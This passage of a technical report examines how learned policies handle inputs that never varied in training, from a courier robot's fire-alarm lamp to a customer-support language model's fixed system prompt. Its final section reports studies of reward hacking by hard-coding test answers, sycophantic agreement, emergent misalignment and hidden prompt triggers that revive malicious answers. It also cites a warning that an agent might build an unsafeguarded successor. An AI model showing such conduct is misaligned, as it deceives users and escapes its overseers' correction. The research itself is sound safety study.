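| 0.3 | 40% | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 30% | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Conflicting pairs are probably harder even without the correlation, because the two responses' total rewards tend to be closer. That would explain the gap of almost five points at zero correlation. The fall from 64.5% to 57.8% is the effect of the correlation. Ordinary test accuracy fell by less than two points, so it hardly shows this effect. In the full collection the correlation between the two scores is 0.63, so a reward model trained on it without adjustment would have results close to those in the third row.

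Overlap was weak in this experiment but never absent, so the models could in principle have recovered the right weights with unlimited data. Another experiment varied overlap down to zero. Its data came from people who judged responses for either helpfulness or harmlessness, and who mostly wrote different kinds of prompts for each. An extended version of the data adds artificial judgements of each prompt by the other standard, which let the researchers choose how often prompt type and standard differed. Each training set had 30,000 examples.

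They compared three designs. The basic model receives the standard as an extra input. The multihead model has shared features and a separate output for each standard. The adversarial model is a multihead model with a penalty for shared features that reveal which standard applies. The table gives accuracy, in per cent, on test cases where prompt type and standard differ; guessing would score 50%.

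| Share of such cases in training | Basic | Multihead | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 54.9 | 53.8 | 53.5 |
| 10% | 55.9 | 56.3 | 58.9 |
| 20% | 56.7 | 58.6 | 61.3 |
| 30% | 58.4 | 60.6 | 62.3 |
| 40% | 59.6 | 62.4 | 63.0 |
| 50% | 60.0 | 62.9 | 63.7 |

Without any overlap, all three designs stayed below 55%, and the most elaborate did slightly worse than the simplest. With a share of 10%, the adversarial model gained 5.4 points and the basic model gained only one. A better design can therefore benefit more from a small amount of variation, but in this experiment it could not make up for having none. As the share rose from 0% to 50%, the adversarial model's accuracy on the ordinary combinations fell slightly, from 68.4% to 66.3%.

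Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend that people collecting such data deliberately create the missing combinations, for example by generating two responses to the same prompt that differ in only one feature. This requires a language model that can change one feature without changing the others.

### Which inputs to vary first

An audit may turn up dozens of constant inputs, and each takes work to vary. In *Guiding Data Collection via Factored Scaling Curves*, Zha, Badithela and colleagues (2025) propose a way to choose which factors to vary for robot arms that learn from human demonstrations. For each factor, such as lighting or table height, they remove the demonstrations that vary it, put them back in stages, and retrain and test the policy at each stage. They fit a curve to the results to predict how much the policy would gain from more demonstrations that vary that factor, then spend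 the data collection budget on the factor, or pair of factors, with the largest predicted gain.

In five simulated tasks with 100 extra demonstrations, the average success rate was 66.9%, compared with 55.4% when the researchers divided the demonstrations equally among the factors and 58.5% when they used them all for the factor where the policy did worst. More data apparently don't always help most on the policy's worst factor.

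These curves would need two changes for the courier robot. No existing demonstrations vary a constant input, so there are none to remove and put back, and the engineers would first have to make a small trial batch. Zha and colleagues also measure average success in the target environment, which would hardly change if the robot learned to handle a fire that happens once in ten years. The engineers should instead weight each situation by the harm a failure would do. They should start with inputs where a change altered the robot's behaviour in earlier tests and could do serious damage.

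### Independently or together, and how often

If the engineers vary one input at a time and keep the rest at their usual values, training still lacks combinations of unusual values. Varying the inputs independently produces these combinations, but very seldom if each value is rare. If the lamp, smoke and night each occur in 10% of episodes, all three occur together in only 0.1%. If each occurs in half of the episodes, all three occur together in 12.5%. With twenty such inputs, any three still occur together in 12.5% of episodes, although most of the million or so complete combinations will never occur. Independent variation at high rates therefore covers every pair and trio of inputs well, which is probably enough unless the right action depends on many inputs at once.

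The engineers can use the limit ε/α to choose a rate. Suppose repeated training runs differ by 0.02 in training reward, so some are at least that far from the best. If an average loss of 0.1 with the lamp on is acceptable, α should be at least 0.02/0.1, or 20%. The maze results suggest starting at 10% or more when nothing else is known.

A high rate of lamp-on episodes does not make the robot expect fires everywhere, as long as it can see whether the lamp is on. The best action in each situation does not depend on how often that situation occurs in training. Frequency matters when the robot can't distinguish two situations that call for different actions. If 60% of lamp-on episodes in the building are alarm tests and the robot can't tell them from real alarms, the simulator should keep that proportion among its lamp-on episodes, or adjust it deliberately if one mistake is worse than the other.

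Varying the input from the start is probably better than adding variation to a finished policy. When Brown and Young trained maze agents on one goal and then on another that shared a feature with it, the agents valued the second goal's new feature much less than when the goals had nothing in common. Reversing the order of the two goals could change the agents' final preferences considerably. This is only indirect evidence, because neither stage began varying an input that had been constant. But a robot that already earns nearly full reward by following corridors and parcels may likewise be slow to learn to respond to a lamp.

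### Checking that the share was enough

The engineers can't tell from the overall training reward whether the share of lamp-on episodes was large enough, because rare failures barely lower it. They need to record the reward in lamp-on episodes separately and compare it with a realistic maximum. Abdel Sadek and colleagues took this maximum from agents trained only on distinguishing levels, because some of their test mazes had no solution. The engineers could likewise train a robot only on lamp-on episodes and use its score as the maximum.

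They can then retrain with twice the share and several random seeds. If the reward with the lamp on goes up, the original share was too small. If it stays the same but is well below the maximum, more episodes of the same kind are unlikely to help, and the problem may be the reward function or the range of situations.

An agent with a good average score can also fail in particular cases. For each kind of training in the corner maze, Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested one agent on 122 copies of a maze that differed only in where the cheese was. Some agents did badly when the cheese was in certain positions but coped with most others. The engineers could run the same kind of test on one floor plan, placing the fire in each room in turn, including rooms where no fire started during training.

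Finally, they should repeat the audit on the new training log, because the added episodes can introduce new constant inputs, such as a time of day that is the same in every simulated fire.

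## Limiting the dependence when the input cannot be varied

Some inputs are too expensive or too dangerous to vary. The engineers may have no realistic simulation of smoke and crowds, and lighting fires in an office to train a courier robot would be too dangerous. The robot may still meet a lit lamp one day, so they have to decide beforehand whether it should ignore the lamp or act cautiously.

### Ignore the lamp or take care?

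Training data does not show whether a robot should treat something new like the things it trained on or avoid it. In *Invariant Policy Optimization* (Sonar, Pacelli and Majumdar, 2020), a robot has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. It trains with red and green keys and then encounters a grey one, which it should treat like any other key. In *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), a robot trains on grass and dirt and then encounters lava, which it should avoid. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (Arjovsky, 2019) calls generalization to different data "unsolvable without assumptions on the task at hand".

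For the lamp, the assumption can come from someone who knows the building. Suppose again that 60% of lamp-on episodes are alarm tests. During a test, a robot that ignores the lamp earns 0.9 and one that stops earns 0.5, so needless caution costs 0.4. In a real alarm, let h be the amount by which stopping is better than delivering. Ignoring the lamp is then better on average if

0.6 × 0.4 > 0.4 × h,

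that is, if h is less than 0.6. A robot that carries parcels through an evacuation could block an exit, and most people would put h far above 0.6 for that. If the lamp only meant that the coffee machine was empty, h would be zero and the robot should ignore it.

### Why penalties on the training data miss the lamp

Many methods try to make a policy use as little of its input as possible. An information bottleneck, for example, penalizes the mutual information between the observation and the network's internal representation z, so the network keeps only what it needs for reward. The lamp's share of that information is

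I(ℓ; z) = Σ P(ℓ, z) × ln[P(ℓ, z) / (P(ℓ) P(z))].

When the lamp is always off, P(off) = 1 and P(off, z) = P(z). Every logarithm is then ln 1 = 0, so the sum is zero whatever the policy would do if the lamp were lit. This includes Deliver, Evacuate, and a policy that would drive the robot into the wall. A strong penalty would make the network discard details of the corridor, which did vary, but would not train it to ignore the lamp.

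Varying the input in only a few episodes hardly helps, because mutual information can't exceed the entropy of the lamp's state. That entropy is about 0.001 nats if the lamp is on in one episode out of 10,000, compared with 0.69 nats if it is on in half of them.

Sonar and colleagues note that policies trained with such penalties have coped with irrelevant features absent from training. This is possible because the penalty also changes weights that a new feature shares with familiar ones, as happens with camera images. But any benefit is a side effect, and the engineers can't tell from the size of the penalty whether it has occurred.

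Invariance methods have the same limitation. Sonar and colleagues divide training into domains, such as one with red keys and one with green keys, and look for a representation on which a single policy is the best possible in every domain. A policy that depends on key colour is likely to fall short in at least one of them. In practice, they give each domain its own policy and let the robot act on the average of these policies. They update each domain's policy in turn so that the average earns more reward in that domain. The resulting robot handled new key colours much better than one trained in the ordinary way.

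The method needs domains that differ in the irrelevant feature. If the lamp is off in all of them, Deliver and Evacuate earn the same reward in each, so both pass the test or both fail it. A lit lamp differs from a grey key in this respect, because key colour varied across the domains and the lamp did not.

Saengkyongam, Thams and colleagues (2021) explicitly assume in *Invariant Policy Learning* that the observed inputs have full support in every environment, so that moving to a new environment involves no extrapolation. A lamp that was off in every training building violates this assumption if it can come on in a new one. Their method addresses a different problem, hidden variables that affect both an input and the reward. Suppose the robot's microphone reading partly reflects how crowded the corridors are, but ventilation noise differs between buildings. A given noise level then indicates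 different levels of crowding in different buildings, so an invariant policy leaves it out. They prove that, under suitable assumptions, the best invariant policy generalizes to unseen environments.

### Removing the input

The most direct restriction is to withhold the lamp input ℓ from the policy. Its action probabilities are then π(a | x), which can't change when only ℓ changes.

da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, tested this kind of masking on CartPole, a simulated task in which a cart moves left and right to balance a pole. They added eight features to the usual four. During training, the extra features hinted at the best action, and in the test they were pure noise. One policy received all twelve features, and the other received only the original four. The table gives average scores.

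| Version of the task | Four features: training conditions | Four features: test | All twelve: training conditions | All twelve: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 500 | 500 | 416 | 15 |
| Pole twice as long | 487 | 487 | 460 | 23 |
| Pole three times as heavy | 346 | 347 | 490 | 14 |

Masking worked, but the policy with four features scored 144 points less than the other policy on the heavy pole under training conditions, probably because it had no hints to help it learn. da Costa Cunha and colleagues describe the restriction as a guarantee that the policy depends only on real causes. But the hard part is identifying the irrelevant features, and they already knew which features those were because they had added them.

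The extra features in CartPole varied during training. Masking an input that never varied does not lower the best achievable training reward, because whatever a policy does with (x, 0), another policy can do with x alone. The engineers don't have to retrain the robot. They can add a line of code that always reports "off" to the policy, whatever the lamp's sensor reads, and the robot will act as it would have with the lamp off.

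Masking works only if nothing but the lamp has changed, because the code doesn't hide smoke, people running or red light on the walls. If the robot sees the lamp through its camera, the engineers can paint over the lamp's pixels, but they need to do this in training too, or the painted patch will itself be an input the policy hasn't seen. Masking also makes every policy ignore the lamp, as Deliver does, so the robot would keep delivering parcels during a fire.

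### Centring the input and limiting sensitivity

An office robot may have dozens of constant inputs, and the engineers may not want to judge each one. An easy general measure is to subtract each input's training average before training and to use weight decay. A constant input then becomes zero, and weight decay shrinks the weights that connect it to the first layer toward zero, as the small model showed. Training must run long enough for these weights to decay. The method doesn't reduce dependence on a lamp in an image when the weights that process the lamp also process the rest of the image.

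Many training programs also divide each input by its standard deviation, which is zero for a constant. To avoid dividing by zero, they typically add a small number such as 10⁻⁸ to the variance first. A lit lamp then enters the network as 1/√10⁻⁸ = 10,000, and even a weight of 0.001 turns that into a change of 10 in the robot's score for going forward. The engineers should either leave constant inputs undivided or clip the values after division.

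Dropout, which sets randomly chosen values to zero during training, is another common measure. When engineers apply it to the inputs, its effect depends on how they coded the lamp. If "off" is 0, dropout leaves the lamp's value unchanged. If "off" is 1, dropout sometimes changes it to 0, the code for "on". The robot then sometimes observes a lit lamp during training while still receiving the ordinary reward for parcels, so it learns to ignore the lamp.

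The engineers can get the same result on purpose. During training, they copy each observation, change the lamp's value in the copy, and compare the policy's action probabilities for the two. The objective becomes

J_train(π) − κ × average of D(x),

where D(x) is the distance between the two sets of probabilities, as in the earlier tests, and κ sets the strength of the penalty. Unlike mutual information, D depends on what the policy does with the lamp on, so the penalty acts directly on the dependence. It doesn't require a simulated fire or a reward for lamp-on episodes. With a large κ, the policy becomes almost the same as a masked one.

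A smaller κ, or a cap on the weights, leaves some sensitivity. In the small model, a lamp with weight v changes the probability of going forward by at most |v|/4, because the steepest slope of σ is 1/4. If the engineers cap |v| at 0.2, the lamp can change that probability by at most 0.05. The cap limits how much the lamp can change the robot's behavior, but it doesn't limit the loss of reward, since a robot that behaves exactly as usual in a fire may lose all its reward.

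### Policies that return to a default

Another design lets the policy respond to an unfamiliar observation but fixes the response in advance. *XQCfD* (Palenicek, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) uses this design for robots that first imitate human demonstrations and then improve by trial and error. Far from the demonstrations, an ordinary network's actions are arbitrary, and the method would keep the robot close to those actions while it tried to improve. The policy is instead designed to choose almost uniformly among all actions there, so that the robot explores.

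The last layer of their network uses features for which the similarity between two observations depends only on the distance between them. As observations get farther from the demonstrations, the demonstrations have less influence and the policy returns to its starting distribution, which is close to uniform. This would be exact with infinitely many features, but with a finite number it is approximate and the policy changes gradually from one behaviour to the other. In 6 of 11 simulated manipulation tasks, such as hammering a nail or stacking blocks, this network had clear benefits over a standard one.

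These results concern learning speed, and the design would need changes before it could protect people from a courier robot. If the robot's default is to choose uniformly among four actions, it will wander at random through a burning building. The engineers could try a different default, such as stopping, but Palenicek and colleagues didn't test this.

Switching the lamp on also has to move the observation far from those seen in training. Suppose that similarity falls with distance d as exp(−d²/50), and that ordinary observations are often 10 or 15 apart. Switching the lamp on moves the observation by a distance of 1, which leaves a similarity of 0.98, so the robot would act almost as usual. Palenicek and colleagues also measure distance between the outputs of an ordinary network, which may not change when the lamp comes on. The engineers would have to give the lamp a large weight in the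 distance, and they can do that only for inputs they have identified.

### Planning for the worst plausible reward

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead build the caution into the robot's goal. They treat the reward function a designer wrote as evidence of what the designer wants in the training environment, not as a definitive guide to what the designer wants in other environments. Their method, inverse reward design, has three steps.

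1. The reward for a path is w·φ, where φ counts features such as steps on grass and w holds their weights. The designer supplies some weights w̃.
2. The robot works out how likely each possible set of true weights w is. It assumes that a designer tends to choose weights that lead to good behaviour in training, so P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β × w·φ̃). Here φ̃ holds the feature counts that w̃ produces in training, and β is the designer's assumed skill.
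3. The robot draws a sample of weights from the resulting distribution and picks the path whose worst reward over the sample is highest.

If training contains no lava, the lava count in φ̃ is zero, so seeing w̃ doesn't change the probability the robot gives to each weight on lava. Suppose a shortcut over one patch of lava reduces the travel penalty by 0.6, and the sampled weights on lava run from −5 to 5 with an average of zero. A robot that maximized expected reward would take the shortcut. The cautious robot goes around because the shortcut loses 4.4 in the worst case.

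The method also covers inputs that vary only together. In one experiment, two sensors always gave matching readings of the terrain in training, but in the test lava produced the same reading as the target on one sensor and the same reading as grass on the other. A robot that took the designer's reward literally could head for the lava. With inverse reward design, the robot treated both sensors as equally plausible guides and went to the target, where their readings matched.

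In the simple versions, where the robot had a separate indicator for each terrain, the method reliably kept it away from lava. The method was much less effective when the designer's reward depended on a classifier that sorted 50-dimensional sensor readings into the known terrains. The robot then based its inferences on behaviour planned on the classified terrain, which made it harder to determine how uncertain to be about the raw readings.

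Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the robot avoids good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold, as well as bad ones. The method also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and it requires an explicit plan, which is slow to compute in complex environments.

The courier robot poses a further problem because it can walk around lava but not around a lit lamp. Its response to the lamp depends on the features the engineers choose. If the unknown weight applies to every step with the lamp on, the worst case is lowest for long paths, so the robot would hurry to finish its delivery. If the weight applies only to moving while the lamp is on, the robot would stand still.

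The zero point matters too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several and got the best results by comparing each path with the average feature counts in training. When they instead gave the starting state a fixed value, the robot tended to stay where it was if it was very unsure.

### Asking for help

The robot could ask for help instead of guessing. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, using the CoinRun agents that run past the coin. The mentor was a second agent, trained with coins in random places. Whenever the first agent asked for help, the mentor chose its next action. The researchers ran each method on 1,000 levels.

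With five of the methods, the agent asked for help when it was unsure what to do, as measured by its action probabilities or the scores behind them. Help always raised the success rate, but the agent mostly asked after it had reached the right-hand wall and found no coin there, and rarely when it passed the coin. Two other methods used an anomaly detector, which scores how unusual an observation is. They did better than the first five, but only about as well as asking equally often at random moments. Random requests also beat the first five, probably because some of those requests came early in the level.

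To find out how much better an agent could do, Trinh and colleagues trained programs on the test levels themselves to decide when to ask. A program given the raw picture asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was in view and never when it wasn't. A program given only the agent's internal features asked 6.1% of the time with the coin in view and 13.4% without it. This second program had learned to ask near ledges, where coins often lay. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features don't represent the coin at all. That conclusion may be a little too strong, since Langosco and colleagues found that similar agents missed the coin less often than they would have missed an invisible one.

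A network is even less likely to represent a lamp that was always off during training, so a detector that uses the network's features or confidence is a poor way to notice that the lamp is on. The engineers already know about the lamp from their audit, so they can replace the detector with one line of code that calls for help whenever the lamp's value differs from its value in training. Detectors are for inputs that nobody listed, and they should work on raw observations.

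Detectors have not become reliable since then. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) compared 23 ways of deciding when to hand over control, in 19 environments. No method was consistently best, and all fell far short of the best possible policy. To choose among candidate policies before the test, they simulated the need for help by letting a deliberately weakened agent call on the fully trained one in the training environments. This improved the choice in their experiments, but a simulation in which the lamp is always off can't show whether the robot will ask for help when the lamp comes on.

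### What the theory of asking for help assumes

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that keeps learning while in use and can't undo a disaster. The reward at each step is the probability of avoiding disaster at that step. The agent tries to maximize the product of these probabilities, so small risks compound. A robot with a 99.99% chance of avoiding disaster at each step has only a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 steps.

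The paper's central assumption is local generalization. If m(x) is the action the mentor would take in situation x, then taking m(x′) in x instead reduces the safety of that step by at most L times the distance between x and x′. This assumption is provably not enough in general, because in the worst case an agent that asks the mentor for help in a shrinking share of steps is almost certain to cause a disaster. But if the mentor's behaviour comes from a known class of rules that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting without disasters, there is an algorithm for which both the added risk of disaster and the share of steps in which the agent asks for help go to zero over time.

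*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to an agent that also has to earn reward, in an environment with infinitely many states and no resets. The total reward it loses compared with the mentor grows more slowly than the number of steps T, so the average loss per step goes to zero, though possibly very slowly. The bound on the total loss grows as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where n is the number of dimensions of the observation. With ten dimensions, halving the bound on the average loss takes about four million times as many steps.

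Whether local generalization is plausible depends on how the distance between situations is measured. If the lamp is one number among many, a fire is very close to an ordinary afternoon, and local generalization would hold only with a very large L. The assumption is more plausible if the distance reflects what matters for safety, but then somebody has to know that the lamp matters. The mentor must also be available, and a building manager who is evacuating may not answer the robot's call.

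*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) is a theoretical proposal for an agent that hands control to a mentor the first time a simply described catastrophic event occurs. The mentor can then shut the agent down. A more cautious setting leads to more handovers. The guarantee applies to an idealized agent that no computer can run exactly, and the paper also warns that the agent might build a successor without the safeguard.

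### Pessimism when learning from records

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of records and can't try anything new during training. It may greatly overestimate the value of actions missing from the records, and would then prefer those actions. Most methods therefore keep the agent away from unfamiliar actions or lower their estimated value.

*Policy learning "without" overlap* (Jin, Ren and colleagues, 2022) shows what this can achieve for single decisions. The method estimates the value of each policy from the records, subtracts a margin for the uncertainty of the estimate, and chooses the policy with the highest result. Its guarantee requires the records to cover the actions of the best policy, but other actions may be arbitrarily rare. It also requires knowing the probabilities with which the old policy chose its actions, and it assumes that situations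 in use come from the same distribution as those in the records, which is not true for the lamp.

There is less protection for unfamiliar states. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) points out that typical methods never train the policy in states outside the records, so its behaviour there is uncontrolled. Mao, Wang and colleagues add random noise to recorded states and train the policy to move from the altered states towards familiar ones with high value. This made simulated robots more robust to disturbances. A robot pushed off its path can return to it, but the courier robot can't return to a state in which the lamp is off. The method also relies on a learned model of what each action leads to, and that model has no data with the lamp on.

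*Dealing with the Unknown* (2021) instead gives unfamiliar states a lower estimated value than familiar ones. An agent then avoids unfamiliar states when it can, which would be useful if the robot could reach the alarm button. Once someone else has set off the alarm, every state the robot can reach is unfamiliar, so a general penalty on unfamiliar states gives it little reason to choose one action over another.

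### Restricting use to what the data support

Statisticians often respond to a lack of overlap by changing the question. With trimming, they drop the cases whose propensity scores are too close to 0 or 1 and draw conclusions only about the rest. The equivalent rule for the robot is to operate only while the current value of every input on the audit's list, and every important combination of those values, occurred in training.

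The more inputs the rule covers, the more often it takes the robot out of service. If twenty inputs each leave their training range in 1% of episodes, independently of one another, the robot is out of service in about 18% of episodes. Someone also has to decide what "out of service" means when the lamp comes on in the middle of a delivery. Switching off is itself an action, and a robot that does so in a corridor could block a fire exit.

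Another way to stay within the data is to change only what already varies. Zhao, Chambaz and colleagues (2024), in *Positivity-free Policy Learning with Observational Data*, consider policies that raise or lower the odds of an action instead of fixing the action. If the records show action 1 with probability p(x) in situation x, the new policy takes it with probability

d(x) = δ(x) × p(x) / (δ(x) × p(x) + 1 − p(x)),

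where δ(x) multiplies the odds. Suppose that, according to the records, the robot stopped at 20% of busy crossings. With δ = 3, the odds go from 0.25 to 0.75, so the new policy stops at 43% of them. If the robot never stopped in some other place, p = 0 and the new policy never stops there either. The data therefore identify the value of every such policy without any overlap condition on the actions, provided that no hidden factor influenced both the actions and the rewards.

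With this method, the policy can't adopt an action in situations where nobody has tried it, however good the action would be. The method therefore doesn't help with a lamp that was never on. If the engineers treat the lamp as the intervention, multiplying odds of zero by any number gives zero, so the formula covers only cases in which the lamp stays off. If they treat the lit lamp as a situation, the records don't contain the probabilities required for the formula.

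### Choosing a remedy

For an input that the engineers have named, the choice depends mostly on what people know about it.

- If they agree that it should make no difference, fix it at its training value before it reaches the policy. This costs nothing in training and takes effect at once.
- If they know the right response, write it as a separate rule that takes control from the policy. A programmer can write "go to the nearest exit" without a realistic simulation of fire, though the rule needs its own tests.
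- If the right response depends on something the robot can't judge, and a person can answer in time, have the robot ask.
- If nobody can answer in time, choose a fallback such as "pull over to the wall, away from doors and stop", or keep the robot out of places where the input can change.

The earlier figures can be used to calculate when a call for help is worthwhile. Suppose stopping is better than delivering by h = 0.9 in a real alarm. Per lamp-on episode, ignoring the lamp then loses 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 on average compared with the better of the two actions, and always stopping loses 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Asking is worthwhile if the loss from the call, including the delay, is less than 0.24. The robot also needs something safe to do while it waits.

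The engineers can't write a separate rule for an input that nobody has named, but they can centre all inputs, apply weight decay, and run an anomaly detector on the raw observations. The evidence from CoinRun suggests that the detector will miss some changes. If they make it more sensitive, it will also stop the robot for harmless changes, such as a new carpet.

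## Language models trained with a fixed prompt or setting

Suppose the company that runs the courier robots also wants a language model to answer its customers' messages. It takes a model pretrained on a large collection of text and fine-tunes it, which means training it further on a few thousand of the company's own conversations. Every conversation starts with the same block of instructions, called the system prompt. The prompt contains the date it was written, 3 March, and descriptions of two tools that the model can call. The chat template, a set of markers that shows where each speaker's turn begins, is also the same in every conversation.

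A quick audit of the training log would show that all of these are constant. In use, the date changes every day, the company may add a third tool, and someone will eventually rewrite the prompt.

### What the model brings from pretraining

As with the lamp, two models that give the same answers under the old prompt have the same fine-tuning loss, even if their answers differ under a new one. But the robot's weight on the lamp started at a random value, whereas a pretrained model already responds in some way to dates and instructions, because its training text contained thousands of them.

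Let x be the customer's message, s the system prompt, and z the log-odds that the answer has some trait, such as being in Spanish. The probability of the trait is then σ(z). After fine-tuning,

z(x, s) = z₀(x, s) + Δ(x, s),

where z₀ is the original model's value and Δ is the change. The fine-tuning data constrain this sum only at the training prompt. For any other prompt, the engineers can get z₀ by running the original model, but the data don't determine how much of the change carries over. Usually some of it does, because most of the network's weights help to process every prompt. The company's model will therefore probably cope with 4 March. How it will use a third tool is harder to guess.

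Some developers have deliberately left a prompt out of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can make a chat model less safe even if the new data look harmless. In experiments on several chat models, including Llama 2-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024, *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*) found that the prompt templates used in fine-tuning and in use have a large effect on this loss of safety. They recommend fine-tuning without a safety prompt and adding one afterwards, a method they call "Pure Tuning, Safe Testing", which significantly reduced unsafe behaviour. One plausible explanation is that less of the unwanted change carries over to a prompt that was absent from fine-tuning, so the model keeps more of its earlier response to that prompt.

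### Inoculation prompting

In October 2025, two groups published the opposite approach, which both called inoculation prompting. Developers give the model an instruction in the training examples to show a trait they don't want, then leave the instruction out when the model is used.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on school mathematics problems whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. The model also used Spanish and capitals on unrelated questions. They repeated the training with "You always speak in Spanish" at the top of every example. When tested without that line, the new model answered in English, still often in capitals. When the line used in training was about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish with almost no capitals.

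In another experiment, half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French, and the model came to use Spanish about 60% of the time. When the line about Spanish accompanied only the Spanish half, the model never used Spanish without it, because the data linked the line to Spanish. In the first experiment the line never varied, so the model's behaviour without it depended on how the change from training carried over to prompts that lacked the line.

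Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change in general. As an invented example, suppose the log-odds of a Spanish answer start at −6 without an instruction and +4 with the instruction about Spanish, and fine-tuning raises them to +6. Fine-tuning then changes the log-odds by 12 without the instruction but by only 2 with it. Even if that whole change of 2 carries over to prompts without the instruction, the log-odds there rise only to −4, a probability of 1.8%. An unrelated instruction such as "Answer concisely" would leave the starting log-odds at −6, so training would still have to raise them by 12.

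Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tried the method in four settings, with at least five training runs in most cases.

| Model | Training data | Unwanted trait | Effect of inoculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 7B base | Python solutions written only to pass the visible test | Hard-coding the expected answer | With two of four prompts, the model did better than before fine-tuning |
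| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Restaurant reviews that score 3 or 4 if they mention ambiance and 0 to 2 otherwise | Scoring by ambiance | The best prompt recovered most of the lost accuracy |
| Gemma 2B Instruct | Users propose the greatest common divisor of two numbers and are always right | Agreeing with wrong answers | Most prompts that called the user's answer correct reduced it |
| Qwen 2 7B base | Persuasive but toxic Reddit replies | Harassment | Four of five prompts reduced it more than adding a safety instruction in use |

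In the third setting, the constant input is whether the user is right, because every user in training is. The policies "check the sum" and "agree with the user" therefore get the same score, and the model learned to agree.

Unrelated instructions, such as a request not to write C#, worked much worse than inoculation, so a difference between the training and test prompts isn't enough to explain the benefit. The instructions that most strongly brought out the trait before fine-tuning also tended to work best, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four cases. But in the fifth case, Qwen 2 on the coding problems, no instruction brought out any hard-coding before fine-tuning, and inoculation still worked. Surprise therefore doesn't fully explain the benefit, at least for a model that has not yet learned to follow instructions.

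Tan and colleagues also tested whether a response from earlier training can carry over. They first taught Qwen2.5-7B to answer in capitals after "You are Alice" and in Spanish after "You are Bob". They then fine-tuned it on Spanish answers in capitals. The line about Bob suppressed Spanish about as well as an explicit instruction, although nothing in the second training set linked Bob to Spanish. The line about Alice had a weaker effect on capitals. So the same fixed text can affect two models differently if their earlier training differed, even if their later fine-tuning data are identical.

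The method can be sensitive to wording. In the sycophancy setting, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective. Preliminary experiments by Wichers and colleagues also suggest that longer training weakens the protection. Developers have to know which trait they want to prevent before they can ask for it in the prompt.

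### When the trait comes back

The model keeps what it learned under the instruction after the instruction is removed. In two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested, inoculation made the model more likely to show the trait when asked to.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) looks at less obvious triggers. Earlier work found that a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, may give malicious answers on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues greatly reduced this by training with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". Dubiński, Betley and colleagues trained eight GPT-4.1 models in this way and tested them with other system prompts. Malicious answers returned even under harmless prompts such as "You are a direct, honest assistant". The same prompts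 had no such effect on the original model or on one fine-tuned on secure code.

These comparisons are necessary because a model that misbehaves when the "malicious, evil" line returns may be reacting to a cue from training or following the instruction. A harmless prompt rules out the second explanation, and running the original model on the same prompt shows whether the prompt would have caused the behaviour without the training.

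Even a prompt with the opposite meaning can act as a trigger. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained models on 90 questions whose answers matched Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples. The 90 questions all asked for the same unusual answer format, and so did the test questions. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time. Of ten models trained with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", seven gave that name at most 1% of the time when there was no system prompt. With the training prompt, the rate was close to 100%, and it was also substantial with "Never adopt any unexpected characters". With "When roleplaying, be funny!", the rate ranged from 0% in some models to 90% in others, although only the random seed differed. When the researchers used a different inoculation prompt, the name returned only under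 prompts very close to it.

Dubiński and colleagues found the same pattern without inoculation when they trained models on harmless data alongside or after the harmful data. The table gives rates of misaligned answers.

| Fine-tuning data | Model | Ordinary questions | With a cue from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
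| 90% insecure code, 10% harmless chat | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | GPT-4o | close to 0 | 0.41% |
| Insecure code that users request for teaching | GPT-4.1 | close to 0 | 7.1% |

In the first four rows, the cue was a system prompt that asked for the answer as a Python string. The harmful examples in the mixed data were code and the harmless ones were conversation, so the data had no harmless code or harmful conversation. A model that misbehaves only around code fits such data as well as one that misbehaves only in the code it writes. Adding more harmless conversation doesn't supply the missing examples, though later training on harmless data greatly lowered the rate of misbehavior when the cue was present.

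Training a model on its own outputs also sometimes helps. GPT-4.1 was trained to answer trivia questions wrongly under an instruction to do so. With that instruction in the prompt again, 11.6% of its answers to other questions were misaligned if it had trained on its own wrong answers, and 21.6% if it had trained on another model's. Under harmless and opposite prompts, training on its own answers left no misalignment. Training on its own answers did not help Qwen3-32B. Dubiński and colleagues still think these methods may be worth using, since they often remove the misbehaviour that needs no trigger and make the rest less frequent.

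The corresponding test for the company's support model takes little compute. The engineers run the original and fine-tuned models with the training prompt, a reworded prompt, an opposite prompt and no prompt. In each case, the difference between the two models is the change Δ made by fine-tuning.

### A cue that came only with search questions

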